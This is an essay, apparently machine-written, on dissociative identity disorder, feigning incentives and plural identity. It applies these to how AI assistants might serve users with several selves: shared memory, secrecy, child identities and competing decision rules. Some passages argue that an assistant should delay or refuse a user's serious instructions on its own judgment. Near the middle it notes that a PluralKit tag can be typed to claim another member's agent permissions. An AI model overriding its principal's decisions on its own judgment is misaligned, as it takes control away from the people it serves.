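A test that detects 90% of real DID cases and wrongly identifies 10% of people without the disorder can still produce many false positives. If 1,000 people claim to have DID and one in ten has it, the test correctly identifies 90 of the 100 who have it and wrongly identifies 90 of the 900 who don't, so a positive result means a 50% chance of DID. If only one in a hundred has it, the test correctly identifies 9 of the 10 who have it and wrongly identifies 99 of the 990 who don't, so about 8% of the positive results (9 of 108) are correct.

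The chance that a positive result is correct depends on the share of claimants who have DID as well as on the test's accuracy. If *b* is that share, *s* the test's sensitivity to DID and *c* its specificity, the chance is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)).

A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If one claimant in a hundred is a real patient, a second positive result from such a test, equally accurate, would raise the chance that a claimant is real from 8% to 45%. But someone who fakes one questionnaire successfully will probably fake the next, because both rely on what he says about himself. A former employer's memory of him adds more information because he can't rehearse it.

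Honest patients face the same problem when the test is meant to detect feigning. *Experts' Failure* cites a survey that put feigned complaints at 10 to 30% of criminal and civil cases, and *Diagnostic difficulty in an adolescent with dissociative identity disorder* gives rates of up to 17% in forensic settings. Suppose 20 of 100 people who claim to have DID are pretending and the other 80 have it. At the error rates above, the SIMS would flag 18 of the pretenders and 54 of the patients, so three quarters of the people it flagged would have DID.

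No one knows what share of the defendants who claim DID are feigning it, and that share will depend partly on what they can gain from the claim.

### What a pretender gains

If a man who has only ever had one identity steals a watch, the rule the court applies determines whether he would benefit from inventing another.

If blame depends on the identity in control, the man gains nothing by inventing one who knowingly stole the watch. He has to invent one who did not understand what he was doing or did not know it was wrong, such as a small child, and explain why a child waited until the assistant had turned away. If blame depends on the host, the man's usual identity, the story is much easier. The identity who stole the watch can be cunning, as long as the host knew nothing about it. The man only has to keep saying that he doesn't remember, which guilty people often say anyway. Saks's rule,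 under which one uninvolved identity is enough to acquit, is easier still to exploit, because that identity need not be the host.

If blame stays with the whole person, he gains nothing from an extra identity. He can still claim that he was insane when he took the watch, but he would have to show it in the same way as a defendant with one identity.

Better detection would not necessarily remove the temptation to pretend. Suppose a successful pretence saves a defendant 20 years in prison and a failed one adds a year. Pretending then shortens the average sentence whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 21, or about 5%, so it would still be worth trying against a test that caught 90% of pretenders. These numbers are also invented, but in a capital case the potential gain is even greater and the defendant may have almost nothing to lose.

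The same incentives exist outside court, wherever people defer to what someone wants. A woman might promise to repay her brother and later say that another self made the promise. Or, when she and her two siblings vote on whether to sell their late mother's house, she might ask for her vote to count for more because two of her other selves object.

| Rule | Gain after a crime | Gain after a promise | Gain in the family vote |
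|---|---|---|---|
| The identity in control counts | An excuse, if that identity did not understand the act | She can disown it by saying that someone else is now in control | She can reopen the vote whenever a new identity appears |
| The host counts | An excuse, if the host knew nothing | She can disown it by saying that the host never agreed | She can cancel a vote by saying that the host did not cast it |
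| The whole person counts | None from the extra identity | None; the promise stands | None; she has one vote |

If three siblings gave every identity a vote in a family decision, a sister who claimed three identities would have three of the five votes and could decide the matter alone. Her siblings could respond only by accusing her of lying or by claiming additional identities themselves.

### Ignoring the number of selves

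The whole-person rule discourages pretending because it gives the same outcome whether someone claims one self or twenty. The expected gain from a false claim is the chance that others believe it multiplied by the difference their belief would make. If belief makes no difference, even a perfect actor gains nothing, and nobody has to test whether the claimant is sincere. For example, the siblings can believe everything their sister says about her other selves and still give her one vote.

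This rule is also kinder to people like Dominique, who are mistaken but not lying, because nobody has to accuse her of inventing Greg to hold her responsible for the row in the shop. But it can't remove every reward. Friends may still find a woman more interesting for having many selves than for having a bad temper, and that sort of attention mattered to several of the women in Poland.

The siblings can disregard the number of selves and still consider what those selves say. If one of the sister's selves objects because the buyer plans to demolish the house, her siblings should take that objection as seriously as if she had raised it without mentioning another self. If three selves share the objection, it still counts as one.

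The rule is hardest on people who could not control what happened. A woman whose other identity borrowed money must repay it just as a pretender must, even though she could neither prevent that state nor remember it. This is usually bearable for a debt or a family vote, and her brother can give her more time to pay. In a criminal court, the rule could mean years in prison for something she could not have stopped.

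Courts could reduce this problem by excusing anyone who couldn't control an act, however many selves she claims to have. But defendants would then have a reason to fake a loss of control, and the court would again have to decide whom to believe. That may be worth the trouble in a serious criminal case, because detectives and experts can spend months checking a defendant's past, as they did with Bianchi, but a brother who wants his money back can't carry out that kind of investigation.

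## AI assistants and users who identify as plural

An AI assistant has even less evidence about who is writing than a user's brother would. It can't question the user's old friends, and in a typed chat it can't see a face or hear a voice. If it receives the message "This is Tom now, Nina's gone to sleep," the writer could be a woman diagnosed with DID, a woman who thinks of herself as several people but has never seen a psychiatrist, Nina's flatmate, or a novelist trying out a character.

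Some people who experience several selves in one body call themselves a plural system, whether or not they have a diagnosis. Some of them consider a diagnosis a mistake because they don't think they are ill.

### How plural systems describe themselves

The community guide *Establishing Foundations* explains the usual vocabulary. The selves in a system are called "headmates" or "members", and the one who controls the body is "fronting", though several may share control. A person who isn't plural is a "singlet". The guide describes plurality as a model that people choose because it fits their lives best, and says this choice matters more than knowing exactly what the experiences are.

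It also claims that about one person in 50 is plural, but gives no source. For *Multiplicity* (2017), Ribáry, Lajtai and colleagues searched the internet for plural people using two English phrases. They read about 30 blogs and estimated that only 200 to 300 people took part in the forums. By 2023 Simply Plural, an app for plural systems, had more than 200,000 registered users, of whom 10,000 to 15,000 opened it on a given day. None of these figures is a count of plural people. A search for two English phrases will miss most of them, and many people register for an app and never return.

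Most of the systems that Ribáry and colleagues found online reported neither amnesia between selves nor memories of trauma, and said they were born plural. Without the amnesia, they would not meet the American criteria for DID. The researchers had also planned a questionnaire, but people tended to refuse it because their selves differed in age, gender and behaviour, and they couldn't report an average.

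Mckie, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 people who were both transgender and plural for *Reaching internal consensus* (2025). Four had a formal DID diagnosis. Participants reported anything from four members to an unlimited number. Half of the research team were also trans and plural, which probably helped participants speak freely. But the team recruited through community networks, so the study may have missed people who found plurality a burden or had stopped believing in it.

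Plural people also disagree with each other about whether multiplicity always comes from trauma. In *Exploring the Utility and Personal Relevance of Co-Produced Multiplicity Resources*, a study of young people's reactions to a leaflet, one participant was excited to learn that it doesn't have to, while another insisted that it does.

Clinicians worry that some young people have learned to describe ordinary distress as plurality. *Explanatory hypotheses of the ecology of new clinical presentations* reports on adolescents who diagnosed themselves with DID and could recite the criteria by heart, but had no amnesia and only weak dissociation. In *What Crisis?*, a study of mental health in American colleges, a campus therapist describes students who, after a TikTok trend, took a feeling such as sadness for a separate alter. She did not think they were faking. The study warns that people could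 use such observations to dismiss students who have real problems. These impressions come from people who were seen in a clinic, so they are weak evidence about systems who never felt a need to go to one.

### Tools for marking who is speaking

PluralKit, a program for the chat service Discord, lets a system show which member is writing. According to its *User Guide*, the user registers each member with a name and a tag, such as square brackets. When she types a message in square brackets, PluralKit deletes it and reposts it under that member's name and picture. She can also set it to post untagged messages as whoever is fronting, or as the member whose tag she used last, which by default works for six hours. If she forgets to change the setting after a switch, she can reassign her latest message to the right member.

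Anyone can look up the account behind a PluralKit message. PluralKit's *Frequently asked questions* says that a system's linked accounts always stay public, for moderation. Readers see several speakers, but if Tom insults someone and a moderator bans the account he shares with Nina, she loses it too. The ban follows the whole-person rule, and the moderator can apply it without examining Nina. People also use PluralKit to play fictional characters, so an assistant can't infer a diagnosis from its use.

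At least one AI agent can already read these labels. *Discord*, OpenClaw's guide to running its agent on that chat service, describes an optional setting that looks up which member sent a message and applies permissions to each member separately. The owner could let Nina give the agent orders and block Tom. However, PluralKit identifies members by the tag typed with a message, so Tom could get Nina's permissions by typing her tag.

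Other tools help members communicate with each other. Simply Plural records who is fronting and, according to the App Store's *Simply Plural* page, lets members chat and vote on decisions. Lighthouse, a journal site that *Plurality Tooling* recommends, offers shared journals and private ones with passwords.

Users who rely on such a tool risk losing it. In March 2026 the lone developer of Simply Plural, which by then had over 500,000 registered users, announced that they no longer had time for it. Apparyllis' *Simply Plural is Discontinued* set 1 July for closing the servers and deleting the data, though users could export theirs first. *Simply Plural*, a petition to save the app, called it a disability aid.

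Not everyone with DID wants such tools. In *Integrate functions to support the plural community on Discord*, a thread of requests to Discord, some systems ask for built-in support because it would make speaking easier. One user with a DID diagnosis objects because they left Discord groups where the presence of PluralKit led people to push it and pry. A "plural mode" in a chatbot could create similar pressure if the chatbot offered it to anyone who mentioned DID.

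Much less is known about how plural people use chatbots. Alex Mar's 2025 article in *WIRED* follows Quentin, who has DID and confides in ChatGPT. One person's story can't establish how often this happens or whether it usually helps. There appears to be no controlled study of chatbot use among people who have DID or identify as plural.

### How developers define a user

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and end users. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them" and to consider their deeper interests as well as what they ask for.

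This wording doesn't settle whether Nina and Tom are one end user, who is using a new name and may have changed her mind, or two end users who share a login. Either reading is an inference, and so is any claim that Anthropic has taken a side on plurality.

Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that could go wrong. A model that learned to follow it even when it didn't serve the person might conclude that it cared more about covering itself than about helping. It seems to follow that Claude should not recommend a therapist just because Tom appears. Claude could still suggest one if Nina was frightened by gaps in her memory or was in danger.

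OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 edition, lists rules to support users in mental health discussions, to give information without regulated advice, and not to encourage self-harm. These rules clearly cover a member of a plural system who talks about suicide, but they don't specify whether supporting Tom includes agreeing that he is a separate person.

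### Names and forms of address

A chatbot will usually use whatever name the user gives in the conversation. Calling the user Tom doesn't commit it to a view about how many people there are, just as using an author's pen name doesn't. But an assistant that has stored the user's name as Nina may greet Tom by the wrong name. One of the plural systems that Mckie and colleagues interviewed asked people to use two names interchangeably when two members were fronting, but many people found this too complicated and just picked one. An assistant can avoid this difficulty by using the name given in the current conversation, or no name if none was given.

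An AI assistant should not ask a user who identifies as plural which self is present every time. Ribáry and colleagues interviewed a student with a DID diagnosis who had eight selves, one of whom thought the others were made up. If an assistant tried to be respectful by asking that self "Which of you is this?", it would contradict the user, because the question assumes that the others are real.

### Memory that every identity shares

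Chatbots that store memories normally store them by account. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison described how Claude searched a user's past chats when it judged them relevant, and showed the user each search. ChatGPT didn't leave that decision to the model, and Willison complained that he couldn't see enough of what its memory added to a conversation. With either design, if Nina and Tom share an account, what Nina writes on Monday can shape the answer Tom gets on Thursday.

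For some systems this would be an advantage. Several of Mckie and colleagues' participants couldn't communicate internally at first, so they left notes for each other in a journal. One system began with questions such as "What is your name? How old are you?" and later moved to a private Discord channel. An assistant could also pass on messages like these, and might spare the woman who wanted to sell her flat a confused phone call to her lawyer.

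Shared memory can also do harm. Suppose Nina describes a childhood assault by an uncle, and Tom reports no memory of it. Later, Tom asks for help with a family tree, and the assistant brings up the assault. Tom didn't ask to hear about it, whether he has lost the memory or only avoids it. The assistant should leave such material out unless the task requires it, as a tactful friend would with someone who has one identity.

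Claude could limit its search of recent chats to a single project, a folder of related conversations. A system could keep one project per member to reduce accidental disclosure, although anyone who had logged in could presumably open every project.

### When one identity asks for secrecy

If Nina writes "Don't tell Tom", the assistant can't honestly promise that he won't find out, because he can open the same account and read the conversation. The assistant should tell her this before she confides anything, and might suggest a journal with its own password if she needs one.

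The assistant can still agree not to raise a subject that one member wants kept from another, which is enough for secrets such as a birthday present or an embarrassing crush. But Mckie and colleagues cite research that lists withholding information as one of six common sources of conflict between identities, so an assistant that helps members hide things from each other could make their lives harder.

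There are some secrets the assistant shouldn't keep. Suppose Nina takes the maximum dose of paracetamol at noon and asks the assistant not to mention it. At two o'clock Tom has a headache and asks how many tablets he can take. Because they share a liver, the assistant should tell him that there is a record of a maximum dose at noon, even though this reveals what Nina wanted to hide.

Tom may also be a different human being. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), a study of shared accounts, cites a survey in which 30% of 294 people said someone had opened their email or social networking account without permission. It also notes that designers have traditionally assumed one user per interface. If Tom asks for everything Nina has said about her ex-boyfriend, the assistant can't be sure that he isn't the ex-boyfriend, which is a good reason to hold back regardless of any theory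 of identity.

### Contradictory standing instructions

The main chatbots let users save instructions that apply to later conversations, usually for the whole account. On a shared account, Nina might save "Keep answers short" and Tom "Explain everything in detail". In this case the assistant can follow the instruction of whoever is writing, because a long answer to Tom does Nina no harm.

Plural systems often seem to do the same. Mckie and colleagues found that whoever was fronting generally chose the day's clothes without asking, but that lasting decisions, such as medical transition, needed discussion. In one large system, "managers" collected opinions from the members in their area and then met. Another participant said that their system talked until they reached something everyone could accept, rather than counting one vote per member. One system didn't make drastic changes when there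 was strong disagreement. Others gave more say to members who fronted often, since they had to live with the result.

Brennan's example of a patient whose identities disagreed about hormone therapy, Sarah and Jamie, comes from the interviews by Ribáry and colleagues. They sound much more cooperative in the original account. They scheduled who got which hours, and each said they remembered exactly what the other did. Deciding to start hormones took two years. When the physical changes bothered Sarah, Jamie stopped taking the hormones for the time being.

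Not every system manages this. A participant in Mckie and colleagues' study recalled that in the early days someone would shave their head or throw out all their masculine clothes without consulting anybody.

Suppose Nina has saved the instruction "Never help me write to my mother", and Tom asks for a letter to her. The assistant could mention the instruction, which Tom can read in the settings, and ask whether it still applies. If he says it doesn't, writing a draft does little harm, because Nina can delete it. But before sending the letter, the assistant would have to decide whose instruction counts.

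### An identity that presents as a child

Many systems include members who are children, often called Littles. If someone writes from a 35-year-old woman's account and says she is Poppy, aged six, the assistant might be talking to the woman in a childlike state or to her daughter. It can't tell which, but it often doesn't need to, because simple words and a story about a hedgehog suit both.

Sexual conversation is inappropriate whether Poppy is a child or an adult, and whatever age the account gives. If she is an adult, she may be unable at that moment to appraise what she is doing, which was the issue in the Oshkosh trial. The assistant also should not spend the account holder's money just because Poppy authorizes it.

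Current products set limits by the user's age. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced new guardrails for younger ChatGPT users and wrote that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. An adult with a child identity is not a minor, so such limits shouldn't apply to her permanently. But if a product guesses age from how people write, an evening with Poppy might lead it to restrict what Nina can ask the next morning. She would need a way to correct the mistake without explaining her psychiatric history.

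### Suggesting identities or denying them

Experts prompted Bianchi to produce new identities with a question or a hint. A chatbot could easily do the same by asking whether anyone else would like to talk, and it could also give each new identity an age, a favourite song and a tragic past. If suggestion can help to produce DID, as the sociocognitive account holds, such a conversation might harm a lonely teenager who reads her moods as alters.

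The best available evidence concerns other conditions. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports on an analysis of thousands of patients' health records that found cases where chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made eating disorders worse. Such records can't show how common these harms are among users who never see a psychiatrist. Columbia Magazine reports that researchers at Columbia University see no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect that the people affected were already close to serious illness, and that personalised feedback makes a chatbot more persuasive.

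This applies only partly to plurality. Unlike a man who wrongly believes his neighbours have bugged his kettle, a woman who says she experiences herself as several people may be describing her experience accurately, even if there is only one person. But if Tom says that an overdose would kill Nina, who shares his body, and leave him alive, his mistake could kill them both, and the assistant should tell him clearly that he is wrong.

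Denial also carries a risk. One participant told Mckie and colleagues about a psychiatrist who was uncomfortable with their transitioning while some members were not male, and who wanted them to integrate first. They agreed because they felt they had to. The members later separated again, and the experience put the participant off therapy for years. Sarah said the one therapist who knew about her and Jamie did not want to meet her. A user who expects the same response from a chatbot may stop mentioning the other members, including the one who is thinking about suicide.

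The assistant can avoid both risks fairly safely by using the names it is given, responding to what each member says, and leaving it to the user to bring up new members. It doesn't need to tell Tom that he isn't real or assure him that he is a separate person. If asked, it can say that experts disagree. Little is lost this way, since an assistant is unlikely to harm anyone by not asking for another headmate.

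Addressing each identity by name may not be neutral. ISSTD warns therapists about words that make identities seem separate. A therapist who forgets this might use such words for an hour a week, while a chatbot might say "Good morning, Tom" every day for a year. A trial could test whether that matters by randomly assigning consenting adults with DID to an assistant that uses each identity's name or to an equally friendly one that uses no names. After six months, researchers could compare the two groups' distress, memory gaps and number of identities, and how many people had stopped confiding in the assistant.

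## Rules by which an AI could decide whose preferences to follow

An AI assistant has to keep some record of what its user wants, and its developers usually assume that one body has one set of preferences. That is close enough for most users. But if Nina and Tom share a body and an account, they may want incompatible things, and the assistant then has no obvious way to follow its instruction to do what "the user" wants.

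### Goals that depend on a model of the person

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives an early account of this difficulty. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean a system's model of what exists. If a programmer states a goal in terms of that model and the system later adopts a better model, the goal may no longer make sense. For example, programmers might give a system the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the system then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

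His solution is to match each state in the new model with whatever behaves most like it in the old one, and then apply the old goal. He tried this on a system whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which had four positions in its old model and five in its new one. The method matched the old right-hand end with the new one, so the goal carried over unchanged. The new middle position corresponded about half to the old second position and half to the old third, so a system whose goal was to stand in the second position would have treated the middle as half a success.

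"Do what the user wants" is more like the goal of standing in the second position. If the new model replaces the one user with Nina and Tom, the translation must determine who inherits the user's authority. De Blanc wanted translations to depend on how the models work, not on their labels, so the assistant couldn't choose Nina just because the account is in her name. If both write equally often about similar things, his method gives no reason to prefer either. He calls the method ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models.

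The user's own model of the world can be wrong too. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, an assistant can't make them happy, and tricking the person into believing that the ghosts are happy would not satisfy that preference.

Nina has states in which she calls herself Tom, and she wants Tom to enjoy his birthday. Even if Tom is not a separate subject, this wish is easier to satisfy than a wish about ghosts, because an AI assistant can find out what Nina enjoys in those states. But if she asks it to give Tom half her savings, the request makes sense only if Tom can own something that she doesn't.

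### Assistants with several principals

Researchers have begun to test assistants that serve several people, but they usually decide in advance who the principals are. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models. The chat formats had only one user slot, so the researchers put everyone's messages into it with names attached. In one example, a chief executive orders the team to stop developing a new model, an engineer asks to continue, and the assistant should follow the executive.

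Conflict made nearly all the models less accurate at following instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%. Every simulated user came with a role and a level of authority, and an assistant would not have that help with Nina and Tom. Yang and colleagues also warn that a fixed ranking is part of their test, not advice for real products.

Other work leaves a similar gap. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that engineering alone can't resolve conflicts between principals, because someone has to decide whose interests come first. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, comes closer to Nina's case by asking what to do if a single user has inconsistent or changing interests.

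### Ten openings and ten closings

An assistant might try to count its principals by watching what they do. Suppose a household robot sees a split-brain patient's right hand open a drawer ten times and the left hand close it each time. If there is one chooser who doesn't care whether the drawer is open, each of the 20 movements had a 50% chance of going the other way, so the probability of this record is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If each hand has its own aim and keeps to it 95% of the time, the probability is 0.95^20, or about 0.36.

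The model with two aims makes the record about 375,000 times as probable. But suppose that the left hand has no aim, and by reflex undoes whatever the right hand does 95% of the time. The probability is again 0.36. The record therefore supports two controllers over one indifferent chooser, but doesn't show that there are two holders of preferences. (One person who liked to open drawers with her right hand and shut them with her left would also produce this record, although she presumably wouldn't complain about it.)

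Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give a general method for such comparisons. They call something a device if the observer describes it by its reactions, and an agent if the observer describes it by its goal. Starting from equal odds, the probability that it is an agent is

P(agent | record) = *G* / (*G* + *D*),

where *G* is the probability of the record if it is an agent and *D* the probability if it is a device. For the left hand, this gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36), or 50%, which is where the robot started. A thermostat is a similar borderline case. "Start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

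The robot could learn more if the right hand shut an open drawer. A left hand that reversed the right hand's actions would open it again, while one that wanted the drawer shut would leave it alone. The probability that the left hand would leave it alone three times in a row is 0.95^3, or about 0.86, if it wanted the drawer shut, and 0.05^3, or about 0.0001, if it reversed the right hand's actions. However, a reflex to shut any open drawer would produce the same result, so the robot would have to test for that next.

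*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that tests of this kind can't settle the matter alone. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants if the planning that turns wants into actions is odd enough. When the left hand shuts the drawer, its controller may want the drawer shut and act sensibly, want it open and always do the opposite of what would help, or want nothing. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because the last two explanations are about as simple as the first, or simpler.

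Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. One is presumably that people rarely work against everything they want. A robot needs such assumptions to serve any user. A split-brain patient's left hand is a special problem because people disagree about whether it belongs to somebody with wants of their own.

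*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the number of agents also depends on where an observer draws the boundary. It mentions Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The patient is one agent who can't make up her mind if the boundary surrounds her whole body, but two agents with opposing aims if a separate boundary surrounds each hemisphere and its hand. The paper calls such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because an observer who draws the boundary around each hemisphere can predict much better what will happen to the drawer. But that better prediction doesn't give an AI a reason to let the left hand decide whether the drawer stays shut.

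*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) analysed the movements of ten thirsty mice that had explored a dark maze for seven hours. The researchers' program explained the movements as switches between three aims, which they identified as finding water, going home and exploring. It predicted the movements better than the methods they compared it with. The researchers chose the number three, partly because the fit levelled off once they allowed four, and having three aims doesn't make a mouse three animals. A similar program might find that the user wants different things as Nina and as Tom. That would help an assistant guess what to suggest to each, but it wouldn't show that the assistant had two principals.

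Looking inside the brain could provide better evidence. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to inferring agency from behaviour alone, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. The proposed experiment in which a scanner reads a free choice from each hemisphere of a split-brain patient would partly meet this objection. A chatbot has no scanner, so it needs a rule it can follow without knowing how many subjects there are.

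### Four candidate rules

An assistant could follow the whole person, follow whoever is speaking, treat each self as a separate principal, or follow what the selves agreed beforehand. Three cases show how these rules differ.

In the first case, P.S. has an assistant that can enrol him on one full-time course. He says he wants to be a draftsman, but his left hand spells out "automobile race". His answers are weak evidence of a real conflict, but suppose there is one. In the second, an assistant manages hospital appointments for the woman who agreed to a gallbladder operation on Monday and refused it on Thursday. In the third, Nina asks her assistant to cancel a non-refundable holiday with a friend because Tom objects, although Tom has never written to the assistant.

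| Rule | P.S.'s course | The operation | Tom's reported objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the whole person | Unclear what he wants overall | Cancel it after Thursday's refusal | Nina may cancel, for this or any other reason |
| Follow whoever is speaking | Drafting, unless someone questions the right hemisphere | Changes with every switch | Nina may cancel, and Tom's view is irrelevant |
| Treat each self as a principal | Deadlock | Cancel it unless both identities agree | Tom has a say, but nobody can check what he thinks |
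| Follow the earlier agreement | There is none | Follow the agreed procedure, but respect a refusal | Depends on how the agreement lets Tom object |

The whole-person rule works well for the operation and the holiday. It works less well for P.S., because it specifies whose wishes count but not what those wishes are, and he may have no overall wish about his career. The assistant might then treat his spoken answer as his considered choice because it is the easiest to get.

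Following whoever is speaking is the easiest rule to build into a chatbot, which already responds to the latest message. But with P.S., whoever asks the question can decide the outcome by choosing which hemisphere to ask. Similarly, a relative who wanted the operation to go ahead could wait for Monday's identity to return and ask her to confirm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes an agent that accepts correction from its legitimate principals from a "submissive" one that obeys anybody. An assistant under this rule would obey only the account holder, but other people could still control it by choosing the right moment.

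Treating each self as a separate principal takes people like Tom most seriously. The main problem is that the selves share a body. P.S. can't take two full-time courses, and neither hemisphere has the authority to overrule the other. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work for different principals, identifies this lack of a final authority as a basic difference from serving one principal, who can always settle a disagreement by deciding.

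*When Two Become One* discusses an imagined case in which technology links two people's brains and merges their minds. One identity wants an antidepressant and the other refuses it. The paper suggests starting by sharing benefits and burdens fairly, and considering separation if one of them wants to leave. That is reasonable for two people who had separate lives before, but sharing fairly can't limit a drug's effects to one identity when both have the same bloodstream. Separation isn't possible for Nina and Tom either, because they can't move into separate bodies.

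Separate principals also make loyalty awkward. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a loyal agent as one that protects its principal's private information and holds to that principal's position under pressure from others. An assistant loyal to Nina in this way would have to treat Tom as an outsider whenever the two of them disagreed, and then treat Nina as the outsider when Tom wrote.

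The rule also gives people a reason to claim extra selves. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) warns that when a robot serves several people and learns their preferences by watching them, they may mislead it about what they want to influence what it does for the group. The robot can at least count those people's bodies, but in the holiday example the assistant has only Nina's word that Tom exists and that Tom objects.

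An earlier agreement can solve this last problem. If Nina and Tom have agreed that each must write any objection in a shared notebook, the assistant can ask to see the note. Nina could forge one, but she would be deceiving herself about her own holiday. The rule also depends on how well the selves communicate. Barlow and Chu (2014), in *Measuring fragmentation in dissociative identity disorder*, report that some people with DID have very little awareness or communication between identities, while others have a great deal of cooperation. They developed a questionnaire to measure this and tried it on 11 women. People whose identities barely communicate probably have the most need for an agreement but would find it hardest to make one.

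P.S. could have made an agreement before his surgery, but afterwards his right hemisphere could have changed it only by spelling out objections with Scrabble letters. Agreements can also outlast the wishes behind them. In an example from *Who are you today?*, a man called Salim fears dementia and signs a binding refusal of life-saving treatment in case he develops it. He does, and seems happier than ever, but then he gets a chest infection that will kill him without an antibiotic. Following the document would mean withholding the antibiotic because of what Salim feared before he had dementia, even though he now seems to enjoy his life.

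### One principal and several voices

Doctors and courts avoid many of these problems by combining the rules, and an assistant could do the same. It would treat the whole human being as its one principal, and whatever any self says as evidence of what that person wants. If the selves disagree about something serious, it would wait or take a step the person can undo, and then ask again.

For P.S., the assistant could book a short drafting course and a day at a racetrack before he commits to anything longer. For the woman with the painful gallbladder, it would relay Thursday's refusal at once and help her arrange another conversation with the surgeon. For Nina, it would point out that she won't get her money back, ask if she is sure, and then cancel the holiday, without having to find out whether Tom exists.

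Some of the necessary tools already exist. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose work affects other people, describes systems that ask for additional approval before consequential actions and record where instructions came from. With such a record, the assistant could say that someone approved a sale on Monday under the name Nina, then ask whether the approval still stands, without accusing anyone of lying.

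Waiting makes sense when a mistake would do much more harm than the delay. The woman with DID asks on Monday to sell her flat and on Thursday to keep it. Suppose she would lose £200 by waiting a week and £20,000 by selling against her settled wishes. If a week is long enough to find out what she wants, waiting is worthwhile when there is more than a 1% chance that she would decide against the sale. The chance is surely higher than that, because she has given contradictory instructions within four days.

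But waiting favours whichever self prefers things as they are, and an identity who objected every week could block the sale for years. The assistant should therefore set a limit on waiting, after which it tells the woman that it can't handle the sale until she reaches a decision, perhaps with her lawyer's help. If a buyer's offer expires tomorrow, there may be no reversible step to take. The combined rule then offers little more than the whole-person rule, and the assistant should leave the decision to a human who can talk to her.

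The delay also shouldn't depend on how many selves the user claims to have, or the user could again gain something by inventing Tom.

Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good judgement rather than strict rules, but accepts that firm rules are useful where their absence would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". By that standard, it makes sense to have a firm rule for how many principals there are and to leave the assessment of Tom's reasons to judgement.

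### A second subject without authority

The combined rule could do serious harm if there is a second subject. Suppose P.S.'s right hemisphere was a conscious thinker who wanted above all to race cars. The assistant would count the spelled answer as one piece of evidence about what "Paul" wants, weigh it against everything P.S. had said about drafting, and probably enrol him on the drafting course. The second subject would then spend his working life at a job somebody else chose. He would have few chances to object, because the other hemisphere does the talking, so a promise to listen to every subject would do little to protect him.

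Identities in DID can usually speak, but a decision may harm them more. *Who are you today?* imagines that Jekyll and Hyde share the body of a man called John. Hyde attacks strangers, and Jekyll begs a psychiatrist for a treatment that would chemically kill Hyde. John, who may be a third person, agrees because he doesn't want to be locked up. The article asks, "Isn't Hyde a patient too?" The combined rule would require a delay because the treatment is irreversible, but if John still wanted it a year later, the rule would no longer protect Hyde.

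One response is to separate the duty to follow instructions from the duty to consider welfare. An assistant owes attention to its principal's instructions, but it may also owe some concern for the welfare of a subject of experience who is not its principal, because a subject can suffer whether or not they are entitled to give orders. A vet takes instructions from a dog's owner, but should not hurt the dog needlessly even if the owner asks. Similarly, adults have to consider what is good for babies, who can't instruct anybody.

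In practice, if a split-brain patient's left hand keeps pulling out a drip and the patient tells a care robot to ignore the hand, the robot should still check whether the drip hurts, as a doctor should. An assistant could help John find ways to prevent Hyde's attacks, such as supervision, but refuse to help him have Hyde destroyed while there was a serious possibility that Hyde was a subject. Hyde would have no right to remain free, since anyone who attacks strangers can lose their freedom.

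The concern a possible subject deserves depends partly on how likely they are to exist. The evidence for a second subject in DID is fairly weak, and researchers still disagree about split-brain patients. But checking whether a drip hurts takes so little effort that even a small chance of a second subject justifies it. Refusing John a treatment he badly needs would do much more harm, so it would require better evidence.

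The comparison with a dog fits less well when the second subject can reason. A dog doesn't want to manage its owner's money, but a thinking adult may want authority more than kindness, and would have good reason to resent being looked after while someone else made all the decisions. The combined rule largely avoids this problem with Nina and Tom, because each of them gives instructions on behalf of the whole person when writing, so Tom isn't treated as Nina's dependant. The rule is less fair to an identity whom the others never allow to write, and least fair to a right hemisphere that is unable to write.

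If experiments showed that the two hemispheres make independent conscious choices, the rule would have to change for split-brain patients. It might be fairer to treat the hemispheres somewhat like conjoined twins, so that neither could accept a serious risk for both. An assistant would then also need to ask the right hemisphere about important decisions, using pictures or gestures, and know what to do if it got no clear answer.

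Developers can plan for this before those experiments are done. De Blanc suggested that, before switching a system on, programmers could translate its goal into all the models it might adopt. Developers could likewise specify now what an assistant should do if it has one subject to consider and what it should do if it has two. The instructions would be much the same for a trial course or a postponed operation. They would differ most for permanent steps such as Hyde's treatment, where a mistake about the number of subjects could end the existence of one of them.
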